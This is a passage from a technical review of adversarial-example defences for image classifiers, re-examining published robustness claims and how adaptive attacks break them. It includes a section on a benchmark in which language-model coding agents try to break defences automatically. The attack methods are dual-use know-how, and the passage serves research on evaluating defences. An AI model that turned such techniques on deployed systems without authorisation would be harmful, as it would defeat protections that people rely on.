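- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones. An iterative attack has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones, despite using less information.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images, even though it could replace the whole picture.
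- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

The original results for thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the thermometer-encoded network's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

Athalye and colleagues warned that the list may not cover every case. According to *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022), researchers nevertheless began to treat passing all five checks as proof that a defence doesn't mask gradients, although a defence can pass them all and still mask gradients.

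Zimmermann and colleagues devised a check of whether an attack is strong enough to test a defence. It replaces the classifier's last layer so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, which means an attack that fails to find one is too weak. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) ran this check on the attack originally used to show that the defence was robust, and the attack passed only 60% of the time.

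### Four defences that failed

The high-level representation guided denoiser (Liao et al., 2018) is a separate network that cleans a picture before it reaches an ImageNet classifier. It is trained to minimise the difference between the classifier's internal features for the cleaned picture and for the original. Liao and colleagues presented it as a white-box defence, though their attacker knew only the classifier and not the denoiser. An attacker who knows both can compute gradients through both. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) used existing techniques to reduce accuracy to 0% at a budget of 4/255, which is smaller than the budgets in the original paper. When they chose the wrong label in advance, the attack succeeded over 97% of the time.

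Stochastic activation pruning randomly sets some activations in each layer to zero, with odds that depend on their size, and scales up the rest. Its designers claimed more robustness with a slight loss of clean accuracy, but their only attack took a single gradient step, computed from a single random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten draws at each step and fixed a numerical fault that had made the gradients explode. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, or about 8/255. Accuracy at the larger budget was below 10% even when the attack had to succeed in ten runs out of ten, so luck in the random draws doesn't explain the result.

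The k-winners-take-all defence masks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps only the k largest activations and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which activations are kept, so the loss jumps between plateaus, and the gradient on one plateau gives no information about the next. The original paper reported that a ResNet-18 with this defence had 13.1% accuracy under attack at 8/255 with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. Its attacks took only 20 to 40 steps, and its black-box test was a transfer attack. Tramèr and colleagues ran a 100-step attack that estimated the average slope around the image from 20,000 random perturbations at each step. Accuracy fell to 0% with ordinary training and 0.16% with adversarial training. An adversarially trained network of this type normally keeps more than 40%, so the defence had destroyed almost all the benefit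 of adversarial training.

"Ensemble Everything Everywhere", by Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), is closer to current refinement modules, and its failure is more instructive because AutoAttack did not reveal it. The defence makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and feeds them to the network together. Small classifiers on several intermediate layers each produce class scores, which a rule called CrossMax combines so that a single overconfident layer can't decide the result. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. It then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers from all of that class's scores, and returns the third-highest result for each class.

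The defence had high clean accuracy, needed no adversarial training and held up under AutoAttack. It also had a property that researchers associate with robust networks: an attack with no budget, aimed at the class "cat", drew something that looked like a cat. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained the defence with its official code and attacked it in stages, all but the last of which build on the one before:

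| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Crafted on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a separate one based on APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

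Removing CrossMax while crafting the attack causes the largest single drop on CIFAR-10. This is the only setting where Tramèr and colleagues expect the attack to transfer well, because the copy without CrossMax differs from the target only in how it combines scores. The figures come from 100 test images, so the sampling error on the 10.9% is about three percentage points, far too small to reconcile that figure with the original claim.

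An early version of the re-test applied the budget separately at each stage of the attack, so the final perturbations could be ten times too large. Fort found the error, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program, which is a sensible precaution for any published attack.

### The 2019 whitening defence

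Asadi, Sarfi and colleagues (2019), in *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation*, proposed a filter that needs no training at all. It takes the feature map at a chosen layer and "whitens" it, which removes the correlations between channels and gives each channel a variance of 1. Then it finds the training image closest to the input and gives the feature map that image's channel means and correlations. If z is the vector of channel values at one position, the filter computes

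z′ = A(z − mₓ) + m_y,  with A = Φ_y Λ_y^{1/2} Φ_yᵀ Φₓ Λₓ^{−1/2} Φₓᵀ

Here mₓ is the vector of channel means of the input's feature map, and Φₓ and Λₓ hold the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of its channel covariance matrix. The symbols with subscript y are the same quantities for the training image.

When Asadi and colleagues applied the filter at three layers, accuracy on handwritten digits under PGD with a budget of 0.3 rose from 4.76% to 90.98%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, it rose from 2.57% to 84.34%. Clean accuracy reportedly fell by about 1.5 points. They call the method "superbly robust against whitebox attacks" because full whitening is hard to differentiate.

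Asadi and colleagues did not test a white-box attack on the filter. They created the adversarial examples on the network without the filter and then ran them through the network with it, because they considered it nearly impossible to pass a gradient through the filter. The difficulty they describe is gradient masking, and BPDA offers a simple way around it. The attacker runs the real filter forwards, then treats A, mₓ, m_y and the chosen training image as constants when computing the gradient. The filter is then a linear map, and the gradient passes back through it by multiplication with Aᵀ.

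In the paper's results, accuracy was 91.36% when the filter chose the training image by comparing pixels, but 19.64% when it compared features at the network's thirteenth layer, where the perturbation had already moved the input towards the wrong class. This suggests a second line of attack, in which making the filter choose a bad match may be most of what the attacker needs to do. Asadi and colleagues did check two of the warning signs, and found that accuracy fell as the budget grew and approached zero when there was no limit. But they used transferred attacks for these checks too, so they didn't test an attacker who takes the filter into account. The 90.98% is best read as accuracy against an attacker who doesn't know the filter exists.

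### GRFD and its 77.21%

*An Effective Adversarial Defense Framework* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports 84.75% clean accuracy and 77.21% "adversarial accuracy" on CIFAR-10. If the adversarial figure were measured under AutoAttack at 8/255, the attack would reduce accuracy by less than eight points, whereas it usually reduces the accuracy of adversarially trained networks by around forty.

The GRFD method filters the training data. One network learns to reproduce the redundant part of each picture, and subtracting its output from the picture should leave the robust features. The remainder is scored on whether a second network can classify it and whether the gradient of the loss keeps its direction when the remainder changes slightly. The final classifier, a wide residual network, then trains on the remainders.

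The tests use the attacks FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack, EOTPGD and VMIFGSM. All but AutoAttack are closely related. EOTPGD is PGD with averaging over randomness, which adds little when the classifier has no random step, and VMIFGSM is another iterative gradient method, which reduces the gradient's variance. The paper describes its matching headline figure for handwritten digits as an average over the attacks, so the 77.21% is almost certainly an average too.

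An average of this kind can't be compared with an AutoAttack result. Accuracy under attack should not exceed the clean accuracy of 84.75%. If the other four attacks had no effect, AutoAttack accuracy could be as low as 5 × 77.21 − 4 × 84.75 = 47.05%, and the average would still be 77.21%. Only the AutoAttack score at the standard budget can be compared with those of other defences.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* found 2.0% robust accuracy after ordinary training on "robust" images, which also counts against the approach. GRFD builds its images differently and may do better, but its result is so much higher that it needs testing with an independent adaptive attack before anyone relies on it.

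### Can language-model agents do the testing?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this with agents, which are language models that can run code and revise it after seeing the results. The benchmark contains 51 working implementations of published defences, along with 24 that were rewritten for a self-study course to be easy to analyse. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and must return perturbed images within the budget. It succeeds if accuracy falls below half its clean value. Sound defences stay above that threshold. For example, no agent got the accuracy of TRADES below 57.2%.

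General-purpose coding agents did badly, so Carlini and colleagues built one that works in four stages. It gets the model to run, makes it differentiable, tries FGSM and then extends this to PGD. With Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 published defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it broke 18 of the 24 course exercises but far fewer of the published defences (the paper gives both six and nine). With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke only 13 of the exercises. Attacking a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model.

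Many of the agents' failures to break a defence had nothing to do with its robustness. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, an outdated version of the programming library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Masked gradients were a harder obstacle, and the agent never correctly identified a fix when FGSM ran but PGD made no progress.

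Among the failed defences, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the accuracy of k-winners-take-all to 2.0%, close to what Tramèr and colleagues had achieved by hand. Against "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", the best agent left accuracy at 83.7%, while the human re-test reduced it to 10.9%. These results date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what agents could do now, because coding agents have improved a great deal since. Adding an agent to AutoAttack costs a few dollars per defence. A successful attack by an agent is as conclusive as any other, but a failed one is very weak evidence that a module is robust.

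## Does smoothing feature maps remove adversarial noise?

Smoothing can make an adversarially trained network slightly more robust, but the gain depends heavily on the attack. In the best-known test, smoothing blocks raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 52.5% to 55.7% when the attacker had to push each image towards a randomly chosen class. When other researchers later allowed the attacker to cause any error, at practically the same budget, accuracy was 7.5% with the blocks and 6.3% without them.

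### What an attack does to a feature map

The idea of smoothing feature maps began with pictures of them. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) used ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared the same channel, halfway through a ResNet-50, for a clean photograph and its attacked copy. For clean images, the strong activations were mostly on the meaningful parts. Changing pixels by up to 16 of their 256 levels also produced strong activations in the background, and the network classified a digital clock as a space heater.

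Xie and colleagues treat these extra activations as noise that grows from layer to layer. Their evidence is visual, and they found no good way to compare the amount of noise in two models, because adding a block and retraining changes the scale of all the features.

The term "noise" is also misleading because an attacker can coordinate the errors across activations, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted sum. Averaging 49 activations shrinks independent errors to about a seventh of their size, but it does not reduce errors that all have the same size and sign.

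### The denoising block

Write xᵢ for the list of activations at position i of a feature map, one from each channel. The block first computes a smoothed version yᵢ by non-local means, a method from photo restoration:

yᵢ = (1 / C(x)) · Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

The sum runs over every position j in the map, f gives more weight to positions whose features resemble those at i, and C(x) normalises the result. The operation therefore averages a patch of fur mainly with other patches of fur, however far apart they are.

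Xie and colleagues tried two weightings. The Gaussian version uses

f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp( θ(xᵢ)ᵀ φ(xⱼ) / √d )

where θ and φ are learned 1-by-1 convolutions and d is the number of channels. C(x) is the sum of the weights, which turns them into a softmax. This is the self-attention computation used in language models. The dot-product version sets f = xᵢᵀxⱼ and divides by the number of positions. It has no parameters to learn, and its weights need not add up to one.

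Next, a 1-by-1 convolution W mixes the channels of yᵢ at each position. A skip connection then adds the original features back:

zᵢ = xᵢ + W yᵢ

Smoothing can destroy signal along with noise. The skip connection preserves the original signal, and W, which the network learns with its other weights, sets how much of the smoothed version to add. Xie and colleagues say this lets the block balance removing noise against keeping signal.

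The formula also implies that the block doesn't delete noise. Suppose x = s + n, where s is signal and n is noise, and the smoothing step perfectly recovers s. The output is then s + n + Ws. The noise is unchanged, but the signal can be stronger. The paper's pictures of cleaned feature maps show the output of the smoothing step before the block adds the noisy original.

The block also needed its 1-by-1 convolution and its skip connection. Without the convolution, accuracy fell from 55.7% to 52.1% under a ten-step PGD attack and from 45.5% to 36.8% under a 100-step attack. The same network with no blocks scored 52.5% and 41.7%, so adding the smoothed map in a fixed proportion was worse than not smoothing. Without the skip connection, the network failed to train.

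### Simpler filters

Three simpler filters can replace non-local means inside the block, each using only a small neighbourhood, here 3 by 3 positions. The bilateral filter takes the same kind of weighted average as non-local means, the mean filter weights all nine positions equally, and the median filter takes the middle value in each channel. If the centre activation is 9 and the other eight are 0, the mean filter returns 1 and the median filter returns 0, whether the 9 came from an attack or from a real detail.

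Xie and colleagues added four blocks of each kind to ResNet-152 and trained all the networks adversarially. They also trained three controls: the plain network, one with four extra blocks of standard layers, and one with four "null" blocks that keep the convolution and skip connection but do no smoothing. The null blocks have the same number of parameters as the mean, median and dot-product blocks. Every filter beat all three controls under PGD attacks of 10 to 100 steps. The Gaussian version did best, just ahead of the dot product. Extra capacity therefore can't explain most of the gain in this test.

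The local filters did less well against black-box attacks. Xie and colleagues used the five best attacks from a 2017 competition, with a budget of 32 levels, and counted an image as correct only if it survived all five:

| Network | Correct under all five attacks |
|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 43.1% |
| + four null blocks | 44.1% |
| + four blocks with local filters | 43.6–44.4% |
| + four blocks, dot product | 46.2% |
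| + four blocks, Gaussian | 46.4% |
| + Gaussian blocks after every residual block | 49.5% |

Averaging over the whole map added about two points to the null result, and averaging over neighbours added almost nothing. The guided denoiser, which cleans the image itself and won the 2017 competition, scored 0.04%. Athalye and Carlini broke this defence.

### How much of the ImageNet result comes from smoothing?

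Xie and colleagues' denoising network reached 55.7% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, about twice the previous best of 27.9%. The earlier result came from adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar class scores to the clean and attacked versions of an image. But Xie and colleagues' ResNet-152 already reached 52.5% without the denoising blocks, so adding them to smooth the feature maps contributed only 3.2 points of the 27.8-point improvement.

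Most of the rest came with stronger adversarial training. Xie and colleagues trained only on attacked images, used a 30-step attack for every batch, and needed about 52 hours on 128 graphics processors for the plain ResNet-152. The older system also used a different network and different software, so we can't attribute all of the remaining 24.6 points to the training. But the training clearly matters a great deal. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) later retrained logit pairing on ResNet-152 and found that lengthening the training attack from 10 to 30 steps raised its accuracy under a 2,000-step PGD attack from 3.3% to 23.0%.

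The gain from smoothing persisted as the attack grew longer. Under 2,000 steps of PGD, the plain network scored 39.2% and the denoising network 42.6%. The attacker could compute gradients through the denoising blocks, and the extra steps did not remove the gain, so these results show no sign of the simplest kind of gradient masking.

A denoising network also won the defence track of the 2018 competition, scoring 50.6% against 48 unknown attackers with a perturbation budget of 32 levels. The runner-up scored 40.8%, and every other team scored below 10%. The winner used a different network, ResNeXt-101, with a denoising block after every residual block. The competition had no matching entry without the denoising blocks, so the ten-point lead doesn't measure what smoothing contributed. Under a 100-step white-box PGD attack, the winner scored 40.4% and the ResNet-152 with only four denoising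 blocks scored 45.5%, though the two networks' training settings differed slightly.

### Clean accuracy with the blocks

After ordinary training, the blocks make no difference to clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues trained the plain ResNet-152 three times and got 78.91%, 78.96% and 78.87%. The other networks differed from the first run by these amounts:

| Added to ResNet-152 | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
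|---|---|
| Four standard blocks | +0.13 |
| Four null blocks | +0.15 |
| Mean filter | +0.01 |
| Median filter | −0.12 |
| Bilateral filter, Gaussian | +0.15 |
| Non-local means, Gaussian | +0.17 |

On the shallower ResNet-50, non-local blocks added 0.7 points.

After adversarial training, the plain network's clean accuracy was 62.32% and the denoising network's was 65.30%. The blocks thus raised both clean and robust accuracy by three points. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 16.6 points without the blocks and by 13.8 with them. A filter that worked by discarding useful but fragile patterns should have lowered clean accuracy, so the gain must have another cause. The blocks may help the network generalise from attacked training images, which can recover some accuracy, as described in an earlier section.

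The gain could also be partly due to chance. Xie and colleagues repeated only the ordinary training, not the adversarial training, which seems to vary more. When Xie and Yuille changed how normalisation worked in the last ten epochs of training, clean accuracy rose from 62.5% to 65.4% with a 20-step training attack, but moved by no more than 0.2 points with a 10-step or 30-step attack. A minor detail of training can evidently raise clean accuracy by about three points.

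### Random targets make the attack easier to resist

All the white-box figures so far come from targeted attacks, in which the attacker must make the classifier predict a wrong class chosen at random from the other 999. Many ImageNet classes are similar, such as breeds of dog. An attacker who only wants an error can make the classifier mistake one breed for another, while an attacker given a random target may have to make it label a dog as a teapot. Accuracy under random targets is therefore an especially loose upper bound on robustness.

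Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, removed this restriction. Their untargeted attack raises whichever wrong class currently has the highest score. They ran it on the published networks at a budget of 16/255 and on their own re-creations at 4/255, each time with 1,000 images:

| Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Random target reached |
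|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | Adversarial training | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| 16/255 | With denoising blocks | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| 4/255 | Adversarial training | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| 4/255 | With denoising blocks | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |

With 1,000 images, the standard error is about 0.8 points for the accuracies near 7% and 1.5 points for those near 39%, so neither difference between the networks is clearly larger than chance would produce. At the larger budget, the denoising network still had higher clean accuracy, but its advantage in robustness almost disappeared.

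The drop to 7.5% is partly due to the large perturbation budget. In images attacked at 16/255, Qin and colleagues saw recognisable parts of other objects laid over the original, so the perturbations were no longer invisible. The 4/255 comparison avoids that problem, and the blocks gave no benefit there.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an independent comparison, ran untargeted white-box attacks on eight ImageNet models and found the denoising network the most robust by a clear margin, with 64.3% clean accuracy. The paper attributes this robustness to PGD-based adversarial training. It doesn't include the same adversarially trained network without the denoising blocks, so the ranking can't separate the effect of the blocks from that of the training.

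### Clean and attacked images need different normalisation

If attacks add noise to feature maps, they should also change the maps' statistics. Xie and Yuille found that attacks do change these statistics, and that the change explains part of the conflict between clean and robust accuracy on ImageNet.

Batch normalisation is a standard layer that subtracts a channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. During training, the mean and variance come from the current batch of images. At test time, the layer uses averages stored during training. In experiments, attacked images produced larger means and variances than clean ones. When a training batch contains both, the layer estimates one set of statistics for two different populations.

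Including clean images in training made a ResNet-152 much less robust to long attacks. Under 2,000-step PGD, the network trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images had 20.9% accuracy, compared with 39.2% for the one trained only on attacked images. The mixed training looks better under ten-step PGD, where the network scored 56.2%, and its clean accuracy was 78.0%.

Xie and Yuille then gave the network two sets of normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for attacked images, while sharing all the convolutional filters. With the clean set, the network scored 79.3% on clean images, slightly more than with ordinary training. With the other set, it scored 38.3% under a 2,000-step PGD attack and 64.4% on clean images. The shared filters served both purposes almost as well as two separate networks would have.

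This does not yet make a classifier that is good at both clean and attacked images, because images are not labelled as clean or attacked at test time. The classifier would need a detector to choose between the sets, and an attacker could target the detector too, as Tramèr and colleagues did with the one in *The Odds are Odd*.

Another experiment suggests that a good part of the lost clean accuracy comes from how the network scales its filters' output. Xie and Yuille took the network trained only on attacked images and retrained just its normalisation layers on clean images. Clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%, closing almost two thirds of the gap to ordinary training, so the robust filters evidently still pick up much of what a clean image offers. However, the network had been readjusted for clean images, so this result doesn't show that a robust network can reach 73%. In the reverse experiment,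 which kept filters from ordinary training and retrained the normalisation layers on attacked images, the network scored 0%.

Changes to normalisation alone can produce gains as large as those from smoothing. One fix is to use the stored averages for the last ten epochs of training, so that the network trains under the same conditions it will meet at test time. Another is group normalisation, which computes its statistics for each image separately and so never mixes the two populations. The table compares these with the denoising blocks, all under the original targeted attack:

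| Network | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with denoising blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% |
| ResNet-152, stored averages | 62.1% | 52.4% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-152, stored averages, smaller batches | 62.7% | 53.3% | 43.3% |
| ResNet-338, stored averages | 65.4% | 55.5% | 44.6% |
| ResNet-152, group normalisation, clean and attacked images | 67.5% | 52.1% | 39.0% |

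The plain network with stored averages does nearly as well as the denoising network against the longest attack, and slightly better with smaller batches. The denoising network is still more accurate on clean images and under the short attack, where it took a network more than twice as deep to match it. Group normalisation gave the highest clean accuracy in the table and lost almost no robustness against the longest attack.

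These findings may not apply to smaller problems. When perturbations were limited to 8 levels instead of 16, ordinary batch normalisation could handle the mixture of clean and adversarial images, and Xie and Yuille cite earlier work in which it also handled the mixture on CIFAR-10. Most refinement modules have been developed for these smaller problems.

### Filtering by frequency

A mean filter is a crude low-pass filter. It keeps slow changes across a grid (low frequencies), which carry overall shape, and weakens rapid ones (high frequencies), which carry edges and texture. In *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, Bu, Huang and Cui (2023) built this idea explicitly into their Frequency Preference Control Module (FPCM), which filters the feature maps inside the network. Earlier methods filtered the image itself, which by their account lowered clean accuracy by four to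 five points.

The module takes the Fourier transform of each channel, which rewrites the grid as a sum of waves. It multiplies each wave by

H = exp( −( D / 2D₀ )² )

where D is the wave's frequency, measured as a distance from the centre of the spectrum, and D₀ sets the cutoff. The inverse transform then gives a low-frequency version x̂ of the original map x. The remainder, x − x̂, holds the high frequencies. The module's output is a weighted sum of the two:

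FPCM(x) = α · x̂ + (1 − α) · (x − x̂)

A small learned layer uses the input to compute a separate α between 0.5 and 1 for each channel, so high frequencies never get more weight than low ones. The researchers place a module near the end of each stage of the network, where they found that high frequencies build up. During training, they gradually lower the cutoff from a half to an eighth of the spectrum's length. The Fourier transform and the filter are linear, so they don't block an attacker's gradients.

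On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Bu and colleagues report these results, where WRN-34-10 is a wide residual network:

| Network and training | Clean, without → with FPCM | AutoAttack, without → with FPCM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 85.13% → 82.90% | 47.42% → 49.26% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 84.43% → 82.12% | 49.55% → 49.93% |
| WRN-34-10, adversarial training | 85.32% → 85.97% | 51.43% → 51.87% |
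| WRN-34-10, TRADES | 84.72% → 84.63% | 52.30% → 52.88% |

The smaller network lost more than two points of clean accuracy in both cases, while its robust accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one and 0.4 in the other. The larger network gained about half a point of robust accuracy with little or no loss of clean accuracy. For ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 57.75% to 58.79% and AutoAttack accuracy from 22.37% to 25.19%.

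In a test of fixed cutoffs, removing more detail lowered clean accuracy and slightly raised accuracy under AutoAttack. At cutoffs of a half, a quarter and an eighth, clean accuracy was 82.56%, 81.15% and 80.32%, and AutoAttack accuracy was 49.08%, 49.66% and 50.13%. These runs appear to use TRADES, since the result for the gradual cutoff nearly matches the TRADES row above. If so, compared with the network without a module, the strongest filter gained 0.6 points under AutoAttack and lost 4.1 points on clean images. Its gain under PGD-20 was 2.8 points, so the filter looked several times more useful under the weaker attack.

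In another experiment, Bu and colleagues fixed α at various values, including 0.5, which provides a better control than they point out. At that setting the low-frequency terms cancel and the formula reduces to x/2, which does no filtering. This network had 81.86% clean accuracy and 53.91% under PGD-20, compared with 81.87% and 54.75% for the network with learned weights. Filtering by frequency therefore added 0.8 points under PGD-20 and practically nothing on clean images. The remaining differences from the TRADES baseline, which had 84.43% and 52.53%, must come from the halved activations or from some difference in training.

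The learned weights hardly depend on the image. In the WRN-34-10, the variance of α between images was usually below 0.0001 for a given channel. The average α was 0.69 in the first stage and 0.77 in the third, which gave low frequencies about 2.2 and 3.3 times the weight of high ones. FPCM therefore works as a nearly constant blur inside the network. It treats clean and attacked images alike, as Bu and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't remove noise from attacked images while leaving clean ones untouched.

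### The case for keeping high frequencies

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, think it is a mistake for FPCM to suppress high-frequency detail. They gave networks images with only some of their frequencies. As they restored more of the high frequencies, an ordinary network became more accurate on clean images, while an adversarially trained one soon stopped improving. They argue that adversarial training had already taught the network to neglect fine detail, so suppressing it even more discards information that the network could learn to use.

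Their module, High-Frequency Feature Disentanglement and Recalibration (HFDR), sits after the first convolutional layer and works as follows:

1. A fixed high-pass filter, borrowed from methods for detecting hidden messages in images, extracts the high-frequency part of the feature map X. Subtracting it from X leaves the low-frequency part.
2. The module compares the two parts at every activation and computes a mask A between 0 and 1, with higher values where the high-frequency part dominates.
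3. It splits the map into X · A and X · (1 − A).
4. A three-layer convolutional network φ rewrites the first part, and the module adds the second part back unchanged:

output = φ(X · A) · A + X · (1 − A)

An extra training loss keeps the ratio of A to 1 − A close to a chosen value, so that the network can't learn to ignore the high-frequency branch.

With standard adversarial training on WRN-34-10, HFDR raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.17% to 85.89% and AutoAttack accuracy from 51.69% to 53.76%. The standard deviation over five runs was 0.34 points for clean accuracy and 0.38 for AutoAttack accuracy, so the AutoAttack gain is well above the variation between runs, but the clean gain is less certain. With MART, HFDR raised AutoAttack accuracy from 51.10% to 53.92% but lowered clean accuracy from 84.17% to 83.43%. With TRADES, it raised AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.5 points and lowered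 clean accuracy by 1.5.

The last two comparisons are weaker than the first. The MART baseline matches the FPCM paper's to the second decimal under every attack, so the two are almost certainly not separate runs. The TRADES baselines match under every PGD attack but differ by one point in clean accuracy and 1.1 points under AutoAttack, which suggests a copying error in one of the papers. FPCM itself scores 52.86% under AutoAttack in the HFDR paper and 51.87% in its own.

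A test on ResNet-18 separates the effect of the module from that of its training loss. The baseline had 80.16% clean accuracy and 47.10% accuracy under AutoAttack. The module alone raised these to 80.58% and 47.83%, and adding the loss raised them to 81.27% and 48.33%. More than half of the clean gain and about 40% of the robust gain came from the loss. The baseline is weak, since Bu and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 85.13% clean accuracy and slightly higher accuracy under AutoAttack.

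Zhang, Weng and colleagues also trained networks on each part of the split map separately. The "high-frequency" part gave 76.54% clean accuracy and 46.27% under AutoAttack, and the "low-frequency" part gave 78.54% and 46.13%. They conclude that high frequencies carry enough information for robust classification. But both parts are masked copies of the whole feature map X, so the "high-frequency" part still contains low frequencies wherever A isn't zero. The experiment therefore supports only the weaker claim that the network can classify images using either masked copy.

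The two designs are also more similar than the argument between them suggests. HFDR's training loss sets the target ratio of A to 1 − A at 0.1, so if the mask were uniform, about 91% of each activation would bypass the recalibration network. Low frequencies dominate in both modules. The main difference is that HFDR has a small network that can change the rest. HFDR works best in early layers. When it was moved to the fourth group of layers, accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.21%, only half a point above the network without it.

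## Can a network switch off the channels an attack exploits?

A network can switch off different channels for each image, but the best-known designs first guess the image's class and then favour the channels that support the guess. An attacker who changes the guess also changes which channels stay on. In *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested an earlier module of this kind, CAS, on CIFAR-10. A network with CAS was 88.45% accurate when a PGD-20 attack targeted the network's final answer, but 45.29% accurate when the attack targeted the module's guess. The same network without CAS was 46.62% accurate under attack.

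### Attacked images activate channels more evenly

The idea of switching off channels came from counting which ones are active. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and averaged each of the 512 channels in its last feature map. For the test images of one class, they counted a channel as active if its average was more than 1% of the largest average for that image. They then repeated the count after attacking the same images with PGD-20.

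Clean images activated some channels almost every time and others rarely. Attacked images activated the channels much more evenly, using the rare ones often and the common ones less, and their activations were larger. Adversarial training removed most of the difference in activation size and made the activation frequencies more similar, but attacked images still activated roughly 150 of the rarely used channels too often. Bai and colleagues found similar patterns in the SVHN data set of house numbers and in 5,900 ImageNet photographs of dogs.

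Some of this evenness may come from the counting method. PGD-20 fools an ordinary network on practically every image, so the network classifies the attacked aeroplanes as ships, birds or trucks. A count over all of them mixes the channels of several classes, and would look uniform even if each attacked image had a normal channel pattern for its new class. A channel that aeroplanes rarely use may also be essential for recognising ships, so a module has to select which channels to switch off for each image. This is why these designs need class information.

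Yan and colleagues sorted the channels by their weight for the true class in the network's last layer. Attacked images over-activated the channels with negative weights, which count against the true class. This finding nearly restates what an attack does, since the class score is the weighted sum of these channels' averages. Their comparison of classes is more informative. Under PGD-20, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 correctly classified 69.0% of automobiles but only 16.7% of cats. For automobiles, the strongest channels also had the largest weights, but for cats they did not.

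### Channel-wise Activation Suppressing

CAS attaches a small auxiliary classifier to a layer of the network, usually the last block. The classifier averages each channel of the feature map f to get a list of numbers f̂, and multiplies the list by a matrix M with one column of weights per class:

p̂ = softmax(f̂ M)

The column for a class states how much each channel counts for or against it. CAS uses one of these columns again to rescale the feature map. For channel k and class c, the output is

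f̃ₖ = fₖ · M₍k,c₎

During training, c is the true class, even when the auxiliary classifier gets the image wrong. In use there is no label, so c is the class the auxiliary classifier predicts. A weight near zero switches the channel off. But the formula also allows negative weights, and a large negative weight changes the channel's sign while leaving it strong.

The training loss adds the auxiliary classifier's own error to that of the network. In their main tests, Bai and colleagues attacked both losses together, at a budget of 8/255:

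| Data and training, ResNet-18 | Clean, without → with CAS | PGD-20, without → with CAS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 84.27% → 86.79% | 46.50% → 48.88% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 83.50% → 85.83% | 52.80% → 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 82.16% → 86.95% | 52.67% → 54.37% |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 89.62% → 90.39% | 42.55% → 51.98% |

A network trained with the auxiliary classifier and its loss but without the rescaling had 83.42% clean accuracy and 44.20% accuracy under PGD-20, both lower than with plain adversarial training. The gains in the table therefore come from the rescaling, not the extra loss.

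Other results in the same paper look like gradient masking. NAttack, a black-box attack that uses only the class scores, left the adversarially trained network with 45.05% accuracy and the CAS version with 83.32%. White-box PGD reduced the CAS version to 48.88%, so NAttack must have missed many adversarial examples. Bai and colleagues instead argue that CAS blocks the attack by widening the gaps between class scores.

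### Channel-wise Importance-based Feature Selection

CIFS also makes a provisional guess, but it uses the two most likely classes and never multiplies a channel by a negative number. A small probe network takes the feature map z and computes a score pᵢ for each class i. CIFS then asks how much the two highest scores would rise if every activation in channel k increased by a small amount δₖ. This is the channel's relevance:

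gₖ = ∂(p₍₁₎ + p₍₂₎) / ∂δₖ

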